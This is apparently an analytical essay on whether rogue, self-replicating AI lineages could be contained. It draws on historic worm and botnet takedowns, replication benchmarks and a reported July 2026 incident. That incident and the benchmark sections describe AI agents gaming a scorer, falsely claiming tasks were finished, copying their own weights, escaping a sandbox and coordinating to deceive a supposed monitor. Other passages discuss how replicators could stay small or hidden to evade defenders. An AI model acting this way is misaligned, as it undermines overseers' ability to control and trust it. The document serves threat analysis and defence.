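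The odds also don't measure how much harm sabotage does. An attack that destroyed half of the aligned side's resources would double the rogue side's odds, which its growth advantage would ordinarily do in less than a year and a half. Yet most people would consider the loss of half the world's computers, factories and power stations a catastrophe. A rogue lineage with a negligible share of the world's resources could also help cause a pandemic, and the odds would barely change. Christiano's argument is about who has influence in the long run, so people could be in serious danger in the meantime even if it is entirely correct.

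The removal rate will also differ between lineages. Suppose 99% of rogue resources belong to lineages that shrink at a rate of 0.5 a year relative to the aligned side, and 1% belong to lineages that are better at hiding and grow at 0.3. The rogue share falls by almost 90% in the first six years, which would look like a success. It then rises, and returns to its starting level after about fifteen years. By then nearly all of it belongs to lineages that the defenders don't know how to stop.

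### What each side can obtain

Companies and governments start with nearly all the advanced chips and the data centres that hold them. A company can also borrow against future revenue, sign contracts for chips and electricity years in advance, and go to court if a supplier cheats it. A rogue lineage can't do these things itself because it has no legal standing. It has to pay for its growth with what it earns or steals, usually through people or accounts that somebody else could cut off, and it can lose everything at a site that investigators find.

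The known numbers for 2026 reflect this gap. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem, while no rogue agents had been confirmed as of June. Fictional forecasts are much less favourable to defenders. In a rogue-replication variant of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, there are about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027.

Populations of that size would be very expensive to run on large models. Hjalmar Wijk, who works on threat models at the AI evaluation organisation METR, made a rough estimate for a model with ten trillion parameters. He assumed that 20 servers with eight high-end chips each might generate 15,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At an illustrative price of $1 per chip per hour, those 160 chips would cost about $1.4 million a year. They could support about 300 agents if each used 50 tokens per second. A population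 of 100,000 agents would then need about 53,000 chips and $470 million a year, and a million agents would need ten times as much.

Smaller models would reduce these costs, and some run on cheap consumer devices, but they would generally be less capable. A comment on *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline* puts the limit at a few million rogue instances, because a model with roughly human ability at many tasks would need so much hardware. Even a few million agents could do serious harm, though they would be competing with a legitimate population with access to far more chips.

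A commenter on Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024) suggested that a rogue AI might steal its way to more computing power than the leading AI companies have, because they have to obey the law and it doesn't. The commenter thought a sufficiently good hacker might take over more than 90% of the internet. That would give the rogue AI the initial advantage, but it assumes the AI can break into almost everything while its opponents' AI can't secure those systems. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, defenders would have AI of comparable skill looking for the same weaknesses, and they could repair most of them without breaking the law.

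### The dispute over chips

Segerie's main concern was an AI that could earn enough to cover its own computing costs. If an agent can earn more in an hour than a chip costs to rent, it can rent another chip and start another copy. He expected this growth to level off eventually, but thought the remaining population might be impossible to eliminate, like an endemic virus. He put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% once such an agent could also adapt and hide.

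The AI researcher Richard Ngo found this threat unconvincing for systems of roughly human ability. A rogue agent would have to evade people trying to shut it down while improving itself as fast as the leading companies improve their models, with far less computing power than they have. Ngo worried more about the millions of other AI systems that would be doing sensitive work with their owners' permission. He compared concern about rogue agents to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China race to build something far more destructive. If the two powers could agree to stop their race, they could probably deal with North Korea as well.

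Ngo also argued that success would make rogue agents easier to catch. An operation that spends millions of dollars on computing resembles a large criminal organisation, so banks, suppliers and the police could notice it. He thought it would be hard to prevent AI systems from committing crimes for money but relatively easy to stop them from spending the proceeds on computing power.

Wijk disagreed about the spending. Nobody tracks the large numbers of suitable chips already in private hands around the world, and a rogue agent could use human intermediaries to reach them. If the United States and its allies imposed strict controls, other countries might keep looser ones. Another participant said they had just rented three servers, each with eight high-end chips, without any identity check. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also doubted that governments could easily restrict the legitimate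 market for such servers.

Wijk nevertheless thought the world could shut rogue agents out of most of the chip supply, and that their position would get worse as governments took more care over new and better chips. He didn't claim that they could obtain even 5% of the total. But he doubted that anyone could remove them completely, because insurgencies and hacker networks have often survived large efforts to eliminate them, and rogue agents could similarly organise themselves into dozens or hundreds of independent cells.

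Ngo and Wijk could both be right. If the removal rate rises as rogue operations grow, the operations will expand until defenders remove resources as quickly as the growth advantage adds them, leaving a permanent but limited rogue population. With a growth advantage of 0.5 a year, that population would settle at the size where the removal rate is also 0.5 a year.

If defenders notice only the size of each cell and not the total number of rogue agents, rogue lineages can grow by adding cells without becoming easier to find. The hardware a model needs limits how small a cell can be. A cell that runs Wijk's ten-trillion-parameter model needs about 160 chips and over a million dollars a year, which gives investigators something to look for. A cell that runs a small model on a few consumer devices is much harder to spot.

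Greenblatt questioned whether defenders would be willing to mount a complete defence. He suggested that they might have to release huge numbers of human-controlled AI agents that would sometimes break the law to take resources before rogue agents could. An aligned AI that refused to do this would be at a competitive disadvantage, known as an alignment tax, while one that agreed would be doing much of what people wanted enforcers to prevent.

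### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal's Mila lab and founding chief executive of the nonprofit Evitable, objects that even if aligned AI could keep its lead, maintaining it might commit humanity to building ever more powerful AI. The title of Krueger (2026), *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, reflects his general view of the stakes.

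Krueger describes a role-playing exercise in Washington, D.C., in which an AI went conspicuously rogue and governments shut it down internationally by unplugging the servers. By the time they had done this properly, a few months later, a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. Most participants agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, partly because the governments had also switched off the AI systems that might have competed with it.

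The exercise shows what its participants found plausible, which isn't strong evidence of what would happen. An AI confined to a few computers would have to do a great deal with very little hardware. Ngo's reply to Segerie also applies here, since governments able to halt AI development everywhere could also make it much harder for a rogue AI to grow. Greenblatt only partly agreed, because he thought completely eliminating rogue agents might be considerably harder than slowing AI development. He guessed that having capable rogue agents at large might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

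Krueger worries about what governments would do instead. If they keep their AI running to fight the fugitive, they may have to let it act at superhuman speed without waiting for people to approve each step. They may also have to keep making it more powerful as long as a rogue AI might be hiding somewhere. He asks whether humans would ever be allowed to exercise restraint. He thinks Christiano avoids the problem by assuming perfectly aligned AI whose own creations won't go rogue.

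The growth formula helps to show when humans could stop expanding their AI without losing ground to rogue AI. If they stop, *g*ₐ falls to zero, and the rogue share grows unless the removal rate is at least *g*ᵣ. Defenders could manage this if removal depends mainly on controlling chips, electricity and payments, because those controls don't have to become more intelligent every year. But a rogue AI that keeps getting better at hiding will lower the removal rate unless the defenders' AI improves too. The race that Krueger fears therefore depends largely on whether defenders can stop rogue lineages by cutting off their resources or need increasingly capable AI to find them.

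Krueger also criticises a growing tolerance for AI systems that misbehave only about 1% of the time, and says he has never seen a satisfactory argument that this is acceptable. Christiano's reasoning could be part of such an argument, since a 1% minority should end up with about 1% of the influence. But it is much less reassuring if one system in a hundred can do irreparable harm, or if many copies misbehave at once.

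In a *Guardian* column in March 2026, Krueger called for enforceable international limits on AI capabilities, so that rogue agents would never become powerful enough to threaten humanity. These limits would slow both sides' growth. They wouldn't recall open-weight models already downloaded, and Segerie expected open-source developers to keep finding cheaper ways to run such models and make them more autonomous. But limits would leave rogue lineages without stronger models to steal, which could give defenders time to catch up without having to build stronger models themselves.

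## Programs and police operations that removed other programs

People were removing self-copying software long before any of it was intelligent. Sometimes they cut it off from its controllers, and sometimes they cleaned the machines it was running on. Cutting it off has usually been much quicker, but has seldom removed the software completely.

### Creeper and Reaper

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the company BBN, wrote Creeper to show that a running program could move between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. It printed a message daring people to catch it. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that sometimes copied itself. He then wrote Reaper, which moved between computers the same way and terminated any copy of Creeper it found.

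In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson said that Creeper could reach at most 28 machines. Their operators were collaborators who had agreed to install the system on which both programs travelled. He said BBN ran Creeper only a few times, without causing any problems. Some retellings instead claim that Creeper overran a network until Reaper stopped it.

Tomlinson saw that a bug could stop a copying program from recognising sites it had already visited, so that it went on copying itself forever. Reaper needed a way to determine when to stop. There were so few machines that it could keep a list and visit them all, unless part of the network became disconnected. But even after Reaper had visited every machine, a copy could have survived by jumping to one that Reaper had already checked.

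Reaper had a full list of the machines, a way into each one and the owners' consent, and no later defender has had all three. When an interviewer asked whether a modern Reaper could clear malicious software from today's networks, Tomlinson said he had thought about it for 45 seconds and didn't consider it practical.

### Welchia's attempt to cure Blaster

On 11 August 2003, a worm called Blaster began spreading between Windows computers, and the number infected at first doubled about every nine minutes. Almost four weeks earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Blaster used, but many owners hadn't installed it. A week after Blaster appeared, an unknown author released Welchia, a second worm that entered through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and searched for more machines to infect.

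Welchia also spread to machines that didn't have Blaster. The US Navy had kept Blaster out by updating its antivirus software, and it was about to install the patch after weeks of testing. Before it did, Welchia nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). This was the first outside attack to succeed against the Navy's network. The network didn't fully crash, and people could still use the programs on their desktops, according to Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003).

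The worm also forced Air Canada passengers to check in manually and interfered with Kentucky's computers for vehicle registration, food stamps and child support, according to CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*. In *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, the Berkeley computer scientist Nicholas Weaver (2003) called the Navy's experience "the final nail in the coffin" for the idea of defensive worms.

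Welchia didn't contribute much to Blaster's decline either. In Blaster's busiest hour, a monitor covering about 1/256 of all internet addresses recorded nearly 15,000 addresses scanning for computers to infect. That number started to fall within eight hours of the outbreak and halved about every 12 hours for four days as people patched or disconnected their computers, all before Welchia appeared.

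Blaster then persisted at a lower level. A year later, the monitor still recorded up to 500 addresses an hour, and about three-quarters of the small address blocks involved had not appeared in the original outbreak. New machines were becoming infected as old ones dropped out, which happens when the reproduction number stays close to 1.

Nobody seems to have known how many machines had the worm. Microsoft reported that a removal tool it released in January 2004 had cleaned eight million computers, but the monitor had never recorded more than 106,000 addresses in a day, and its counts barely changed after the tool came out. Enforcers who measured their progress by the number of copies they removed could misjudge it in the same way.

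Most copies of Welchia disappeared because its author had programmed them to delete themselves at the start of 2004. Van Dussen (2004) estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* that network operators had cleaned only 20–30% of the infected machines by then. Any self-spreading AI countermeasure, like those in RAND's study of AI built to destroy a rogue AI, would need an expiry date at least as dependable, but a capable AI, unlike a fixed program, might change its own expiry date.

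### Cutting Conficker off

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, linked infected Windows computers into a botnet, a network of machines that an outsider can control without their owners' knowledge. Defenders had learned to block the fixed addresses from which earlier botnets took orders. Conficker's author therefore had each copy generate the same 250 new domain names every day and try to contact them. The author could send orders by registering any one of these names, so defenders had to block all 250 every day.

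Microsoft, antivirus companies, domain registries, academic researchers and ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, formed the Conficker Working Group. The group worked out in advance which domain names the Conficker worm would contact, and registered or blocked them before the worm's author could use them. The Rendon Group's report *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which draws on interviews with 15 members, describes an earlier trial of the method against Srizbi, a spam botnet. The security company FireEye controlled Srizbi's domains for about two weeks but couldn't afford to continue, and the botnet's operators regained control.

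Conficker's author adapted too. In early 2009 the group made some small errors, and nearly a million machines received a new version that generated 50,000 names a day under more than 100 domain endings. The group had less than three weeks to arrange cooperation with more than 100 countries.

The longer list also had a drawback for the author. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a name that the defenders missed would reach about 1% of the machines in a day, rather than all of them as under the old system. Some members suspected that the list was a decoy to use up their time, because the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines. In April the author used these direct transfers to install a program that sold fake antivirus software, and almost a million people bought it.

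Despite this, the group kept the author from regaining control of most of the botnet. Its members considered this their greatest success, and not having cleaned the infected machines their greatest failure. One security company estimated that the worm had infected 15 million computers at its peak. Others thought this was too high, but nearly everyone agreed that the peak was above five million. ICANN (2010) reviewed the containment effort after it had lasted nearly a year, and the worm was still on infected machines when *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reported on the group's work.

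### What remained of Conficker

Blocking the domains stopped most new commands but not the worm's spread. Infected machines kept trying to contact the domains, and *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used these attempts to track the infection for almost six years. In the 62 countries studied, the infection typically peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the group formed. By then, the worm had probably run out of vulnerable machines.

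The number of infected machines then fell by a median of 37% a year. Nearly a million remained after six years, and at that rate it would take about another 30 years to get down to one.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national centres that worked with internet providers to warn customers and help them clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries got rid of the Conficker worm any faster than others. Cleanup seemed even slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP, so much of the decline in infections may have come from owners throwing old machines away. Wider computing conditions, such as the use of unlicensed software, explained much of the variation in infection between countries.

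Cutting Conficker off may have slowed the cleanup, because internet providers had little reason to pay for removing a worm that no longer did much. But machines vulnerable to Conficker were often vulnerable to other programs. About 15% of the addresses with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in records of Conficker infections, and 6% appeared in both on the same day.

The group could receive connections from infected machines but couldn't order the worm to delete itself, because Conficker's author had used encryption to stop anyone who registered one of the domains from hijacking the botnet.

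### Emotet and the botnets that came back

Emotet was a botnet that spread mainly through malicious emails, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. The US Justice Department counted 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, police from eight countries took over Emotet's servers in an operation coordinated by Europol and Eurojust. They redirected the infected computers to police servers, which allowed them to send the computers commands.

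They then used Emotet's own update system to send the machines a file from the German police that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April. Because they controlled the command channel, they could clean many machines without a worm like Welchia, but a mistake in the file could also have affected a huge number of computers at once. The file removed only Emotet and left any other malicious software that Emotet had installed.

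Emotet came back in November 2021, when computers infected with another botnet, TrickBot, started downloading a new version. Microsoft had led an operation against TrickBot a year earlier and said it had disabled 94% of the botnet's critical infrastructure, but what remained was enough to help restart Emotet. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had found Emotet on about 130,000 machines, less than a tenth of the Justice Department's earlier figure, though the two counts covered different periods.

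More recent operations have had similar results. In May 2024, during Operation Endgame, police seized more than 100 servers and 2,000 domains used by several kinds of malware, including TrickBot and Bumblebee. A year later, Europol named both again as targets of a second round.

In May 2025 Microsoft and its partners also seized or blocked about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords. Microsoft had found it on 394,000 Windows computers in two months. The security company Trend Micro reported that Lumma's activity had nearly returned to its previous level by July. Also in May, American prosecutors charged 16 people over the DanaBot botnet, but researchers found a new version of it in November.

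The suspected leaders of Lumma and DanaBot remained at large, with their knowledge and contacts intact, and new servers are cheap. A takedown still protects potential victims until the operation recovers, which took ten months for Emotet but only a few weeks for Lumma. Keeping an operation like Lumma down would mean repeating the seizures several times a year or arresting the people who rebuild it.

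### Permission to clean other people's machines

Seizing a server affects one machine, and the hosting company often helps. Cleaning a botnet means changing software on thousands of computers whose owners have done nothing wrong and may not know about the problem. Welchia's author released a worm that patched computers without their owners' permission, including the Navy's, even though the Navy had good reasons to test a patch before installing it everywhere.

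Police need legal authority to remove programs from other people's computers. Since December 2016, a US federal rule has let one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. The FBI used nine warrants to delete PlugX, a spying program, from 4,258 American computers between August 2024 and January 2025.

American warrants didn't cover computers in other countries. In September 2023, Sekoia, a French security company, had bought the address of an abandoned PlugX server for $7. Over the next six months, copies of PlugX contacted it from about 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries. Sekoia had a way to make the copies delete themselves, but it let each country's authorities decide whether to use it there, and obtaining permission took far more work than the technical part.

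Permission to remove a program may not cover fixing the weakness that let it in. In January 2024, the FBI announced that it had removed a botnet used by Chinese state hackers from hundreds of American routers. The Justice Department warned that restarting a router would undo the FBI's protective changes and, unless the owner took further steps, leave it open to reinfection.

Waiting for permission would be especially harmful against a fast-growing rogue lineage. The PlugX deletions took more than four months, and in that time a lineage that doubled every week could grow more than 250,000-fold if it found enough hardware. Governments could authorize enforcer AIs in advance and make agreements covering machines abroad, but a faulty or disloyal enforcer could then do far more damage than Welchia did.

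### Replicators without an operator

Conficker and PlugX kept spreading after they lost contact with their operators, but they couldn't adapt and could only repeat the same behavior on machines that nobody maintained. People had come up with all the clever moves on the attacking side. Conficker's author lengthened the list of domains, and Emotet's operators found another botnet to help them restart.

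Rogue AI agents could make these adaptations themselves. Agents that made their own plans wouldn't need orders from a central server, so defenders would have no command channel to block. Unless the agents relied on a company's hosted model, defenders would have to cut off the agents' hardware and money, which is harder than blocking a list of domain names.

Arrests would help only against people who assisted the agents. To remove the operator of a rogue lineage, defenders would have to remove every copy capable of rebuilding it, which might mean all the copies. If they shut down 99.9% of 100,000 such copies, 100 would remain. If those doubled every week, the lineage would regain its former size in ten weeks.

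Conficker used so little computing power and bandwidth that owners seldom noticed it, and it could survive for years on an old office PC. A rogue AI might lack this advantage, because a model small enough to do the same might not be able to plan a recovery.

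## How well AI models copy themselves in tests

Researchers have begun to measure how capable and how large a model must be to copy itself. They have tested individual skills, such as renting a computer, and complete copying onto servers and household devices.

In all of these tests, people told the models what to do, so the results show ability, not inclination. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Agents have done other things without permission. In a study by scientists linked to Alibaba, for example, an experimental agent mined cryptocurrency. Training can also make a model inclined to copy itself. Palisade Research cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its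 own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents about plans to make it comply with harmful requests. The control rate was 0.5%. Even if a model has no such inclination, a person who wants to start a rogue lineage can tell it to copy itself.

### Money, computers and staying power

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divides replication into obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computers, installing copies, and keeping those copies running outside human control. AISI worked backwards from a successful replication to identify the skills it would need, then built 20 evaluations to test those skills. The agents worked in a sealed environment, mostly with simulated versions of outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies.

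AISI tested seven models. In 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, this was true in nine of the 20. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts would meet it. It is suitable for assessing a rogue agent that can fail unnoticed and try again, but not one whose first failure alerts somebody.

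The models were good at renting suitable cloud computers and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks use. They also struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights and to set up copies that would keep running.

Banks and cloud companies that checked their customers could therefore have denied money and servers to rogue copies of these models, unless a human helped the copies. AISI expected the checks to become easier to pass as image generators improved, and some suppliers rent out powerful servers without any check. It also helped defenders that the models struggled to keep their copies running, since a copy that soon fails has less time to reproduce.

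In some of the failed tests, AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they hadn't started, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skip parts that seemed unethical. A model without those habits might have scored higher.

Scores rose quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. These models were still better at obtaining money and computers than at installing and maintaining copies.

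AISI still thought that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without being detected. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI treats failure on the separate tasks as evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't treat success on all of them as proof that it can.

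### Complete copies on a prepared network

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade researchers told an agent to break into a particular server and install a working model there, together with its agent software. The agent had no help, and an attempt succeeded if the newly installed model answered a query.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These figures exclude attempts in which the model refused. With refusals included, Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 72% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 15%.

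Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models' weights stayed on their developers' servers, so these models instead installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied itself in 19% of attempts, and Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, did so in 33%. Each made fewer than 50 attempts, so the difference could be chance.

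Palisade also recorded how far each attempt got:

| Model | Attempts without refusal | Took control of the server | Moved the weights | Made a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

Later Claude models improved only at installing the model. Opus 4 had already taken control of the server every time, so its successors couldn't do better at breaking into these targets.

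Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy copied itself to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to a server in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped it.

That was one successful chain, and the researchers had arranged for each copy to find the next server under the same name. They had also given the Qwen models a second agent to handle the installation, so the first wouldn't run out of working memory. In most other tests of later generations, the researchers restarted each copy themselves before it attacked. In those tests, the 122-billion-parameter model succeeded in 9% of second-generation attempts and 6% of third-generation ones.

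Even a 6% success rate could sustain a lineage if each copy can keep trying. If a copy makes *n* attempts before defenders remove it, and each succeeds with probability *p*, it produces an average of *R* = *pn* new copies. At 6%, *R* reaches 1 after about 17 attempts. Palisade found that a successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in ten days, giving an *R* of about 14.

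The lineage would first have to find 240 suitable servers, and few servers on the internet have the chips it needs. The 122-billion-parameter model ran on two high-end data-centre chips, and the 27-billion-parameter model needed one. Identity checks wouldn't cut off a lineage that steals its computing power, but the owners of servers with these chips could, by securing them. They have good reason to, because even the single-chip setup costs a dollar or two an hour to rent.

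### Easy targets and large files

Some experts thought it was too soon to panic about Palisade's results, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. One reason is that the targets were deliberately weak. Each had a single, simple flaw, none of the extra defences companies normally use, and an unusually short route from its website to control of the whole machine.

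The agent also knew which server to attack. Outside a test, it would have to find vulnerable, reachable servers with the right chips. Palisade didn't test this at scale and thinks it is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world.

Casanova-Mazet, quoted by Live Science, considered the year's improvement the new part of the study. Claude's improvement, though, was in installing software, and a well-defended server might stop the agent before it could use that skill. If real defences let in only one attack in a hundred, Opus 4.6 would need about 120 attempts for each working copy, and every failure would give somebody a chance to notice.

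Each copy of Palisade's largest Qwen model also required moving about 119 gigabytes, which takes around 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. A transfer that size to an unfamiliar machine should stand out on most monitored office networks.

Copying a model's weights would be less conspicuous in an organisation that works with AI, where people routinely move large models between servers. These organisations also own many of the chips that a rogue lineage would want. Palisade found no fixed pattern for defenders to look for, because agents varied in how they transferred the weights and set up the copies.

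In some attempts the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. Defenders could ask Hugging Face for its download records, but the rogue downloads would be mixed in with those of ordinary developers.

Failed attempts give defenders more activity to detect. Opus 4.5 moved the weights 32 times to make six working copies, which is more than five large transfers per copy, while Opus 4.6 needed only 1.2. Detection that relies on agents failing often will therefore become less useful as the agents improve.

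### Copying onto household devices

A smaller model needs less hardware and leaves a smaller trace when it copies itself. In October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study of whether AI could spread across cheap devices in homes and businesses. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes several experiments, each covering only part of the process.

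Researchers divided Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model, among 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but the boxes together produced only 0.39 tokens per second. In estimating the cost of rogue agents, Wijk assumed 50 tokens per second for each agent, which is about 128 times as fast. If installing a copy took 50,000 tokens of work, the boxes would need about a day and a half.

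A model divided this way is also fragile. If each box holds a different part, losing any one box interrupts the model. With a 1% chance per day of each box being unplugged, a group of 15 would have a 14% chance of losing at least one each day. Spare copies of each part would help, but would take more boxes.

In another experiment, researchers tested spreading by setting up eight virtual Android devices in Google's cloud and deliberately leaving them open. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, installed a working model on all eight devices in four of five trials, and on seven in the other.

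GLM-5.2 worked from a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, on those devices instead of copying itself to them. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, and *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) gives the model's size as 1.51 terabytes. Holding its full weights would take at least 19 of the 80-gigabyte chips that Palisade used. Defenders who found GLM-5.2's server could stop the spread by shutting it down, even if they couldn't reach any of the devices.

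No other open-weight model that Anthropic tested completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. According to Tom's Hardware, the others could contact a larger model for help but didn't make useful requests. Only models too large for the devices could reliably spread.

### How soon small models could manage alone

Anthropic expects this gap to close soon. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Versions that carry their own weights from device to device would follow soon after. The forecast extends a trend measured in simplified tests, so the predicted date could easily be too early.

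Palisade's results give it some support. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made no working copies in 25 attempts, while its successor of the same size made four in 31. Qwen3.6-27B completed the entire sequence with fewer than 30 billion parameters, but it ran on a data-centre chip and had help from a second agent.

Practitioners interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues were more sceptical. One software engineer described models running on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 as "really not that smart" and expected rising memory prices to push capable AI further towards cloud companies. That would limit how many new home computers could hold a rogue copy, but wouldn't affect computers people already own.

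Gaming computers could matter sooner than TV boxes. Palisade calculates that its two smaller successful models could fit on a high-end consumer graphics card, which is far faster than a TV box. Bollinger and colleagues report that a local agent leaves traces indistinguishable from those of a human user on the same machine. The owner of a gaming computer might therefore be the person most likely to notice a copy, because it could slow down games.

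The objection that transfers are conspicuous also mostly doesn't apply to small models. Palisade's largest Qwen model took up roughly one byte per parameter. At that rate, an eight-billion-parameter model would take up about eight gigabytes, roughly as much as two high-definition films. Few people monitor their home networks closely enough to notice a transfer of that size.

The objection about weak targets still partly applies. Anthropic left its virtual devices open, so the spreading test didn't show that a model could get into secured devices. But many household devices are poorly secured, so an open TV box is a more realistic target than an undefended server full of expensive chips.

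If small models can spread, controlling large computer clusters won't deprive them of the computing power they need. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running a dangerous model once its weights are public and it can run on an unmonitored cluster. Even after a limited leak, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made further copies. The paper adds that some models could spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm. A model that takes more than two seconds to produce part of a word would probably be one of these.

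### What slow copying gives defenders

Anthropic's researchers think replicators on household devices might take days to double in number, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. Defenders would then have much longer to respond than at Palisade's rate of one copy an hour. With enough hardware, a single copy could in principle become a million in 20 hours if the population doubled every hour, or in two months if it doubled every three days.

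The copies might get better at spreading during that time. Anthropic had Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, repeatedly set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware. Each new instance received notes on what earlier ones had tried. Banyan Hill, an investment newsletter, reports that the success rate rose from 45% to 61–84% after several generations. The model's weights did not change.

The instances were learning to install software, but a rogue lineage could use the same method to pass on notes about failed attempts to hide from enforcers. Enforcers who removed a copy quickly could stop it from passing on what it had learned. If they captured its notes, they might learn which defences it had found difficult.

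To stop a population that doubles every three days from growing, defenders would have to remove about 21% of the copies each day. That is far less than if the population doubled every hour, when they would have to remove half of the copies hourly. But it is still much faster than the decline people achieved against Conficker, whose numbers fell by about 0.13% a day after peaking. Most owners of a TV box would have even less reason to examine it than the owners of infected computers did.

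Securing the devices beforehand would be easier than removing copies from them. Even after an outbreak began, two months might be enough for a manufacturer to write a patch and distribute it automatically. Automatic distribution would avoid the patching delays that helped Blaster spread. But a lineage that could adapt to unfamiliar devices could move to another manufacturer's products, so one patch might only slow it down.

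## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and how it was stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the public library of AI models, though nobody had told them to. Unlike the Conficker worm, these agents could change their plans when a defence stopped them, so the attack tested whether defenders could notice AI agents without knowing what to look for.

The agents entered Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July and lost their access on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that the agents were its own.

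### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers. The other, which carried out most of the attack, was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

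Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that couldn't solve their task kept looking for another way to pass.

The agents found one another through a service that supplied all of them with software packages. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had turned the service into a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on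 Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, though Hugging Face believed they wanted to steal the answers. Within hours of opening the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. But they thought the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. They attacked largely to fool this check, which OpenAI hadn't actually included.

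These agents believed something was watching them, and they tried to deceive it instead of following the rules. That is a bad sign for any plan to deter AI systems by making enforcement visible.

### The warnings at OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. The first came on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used the package service to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, but the board stayed in use.

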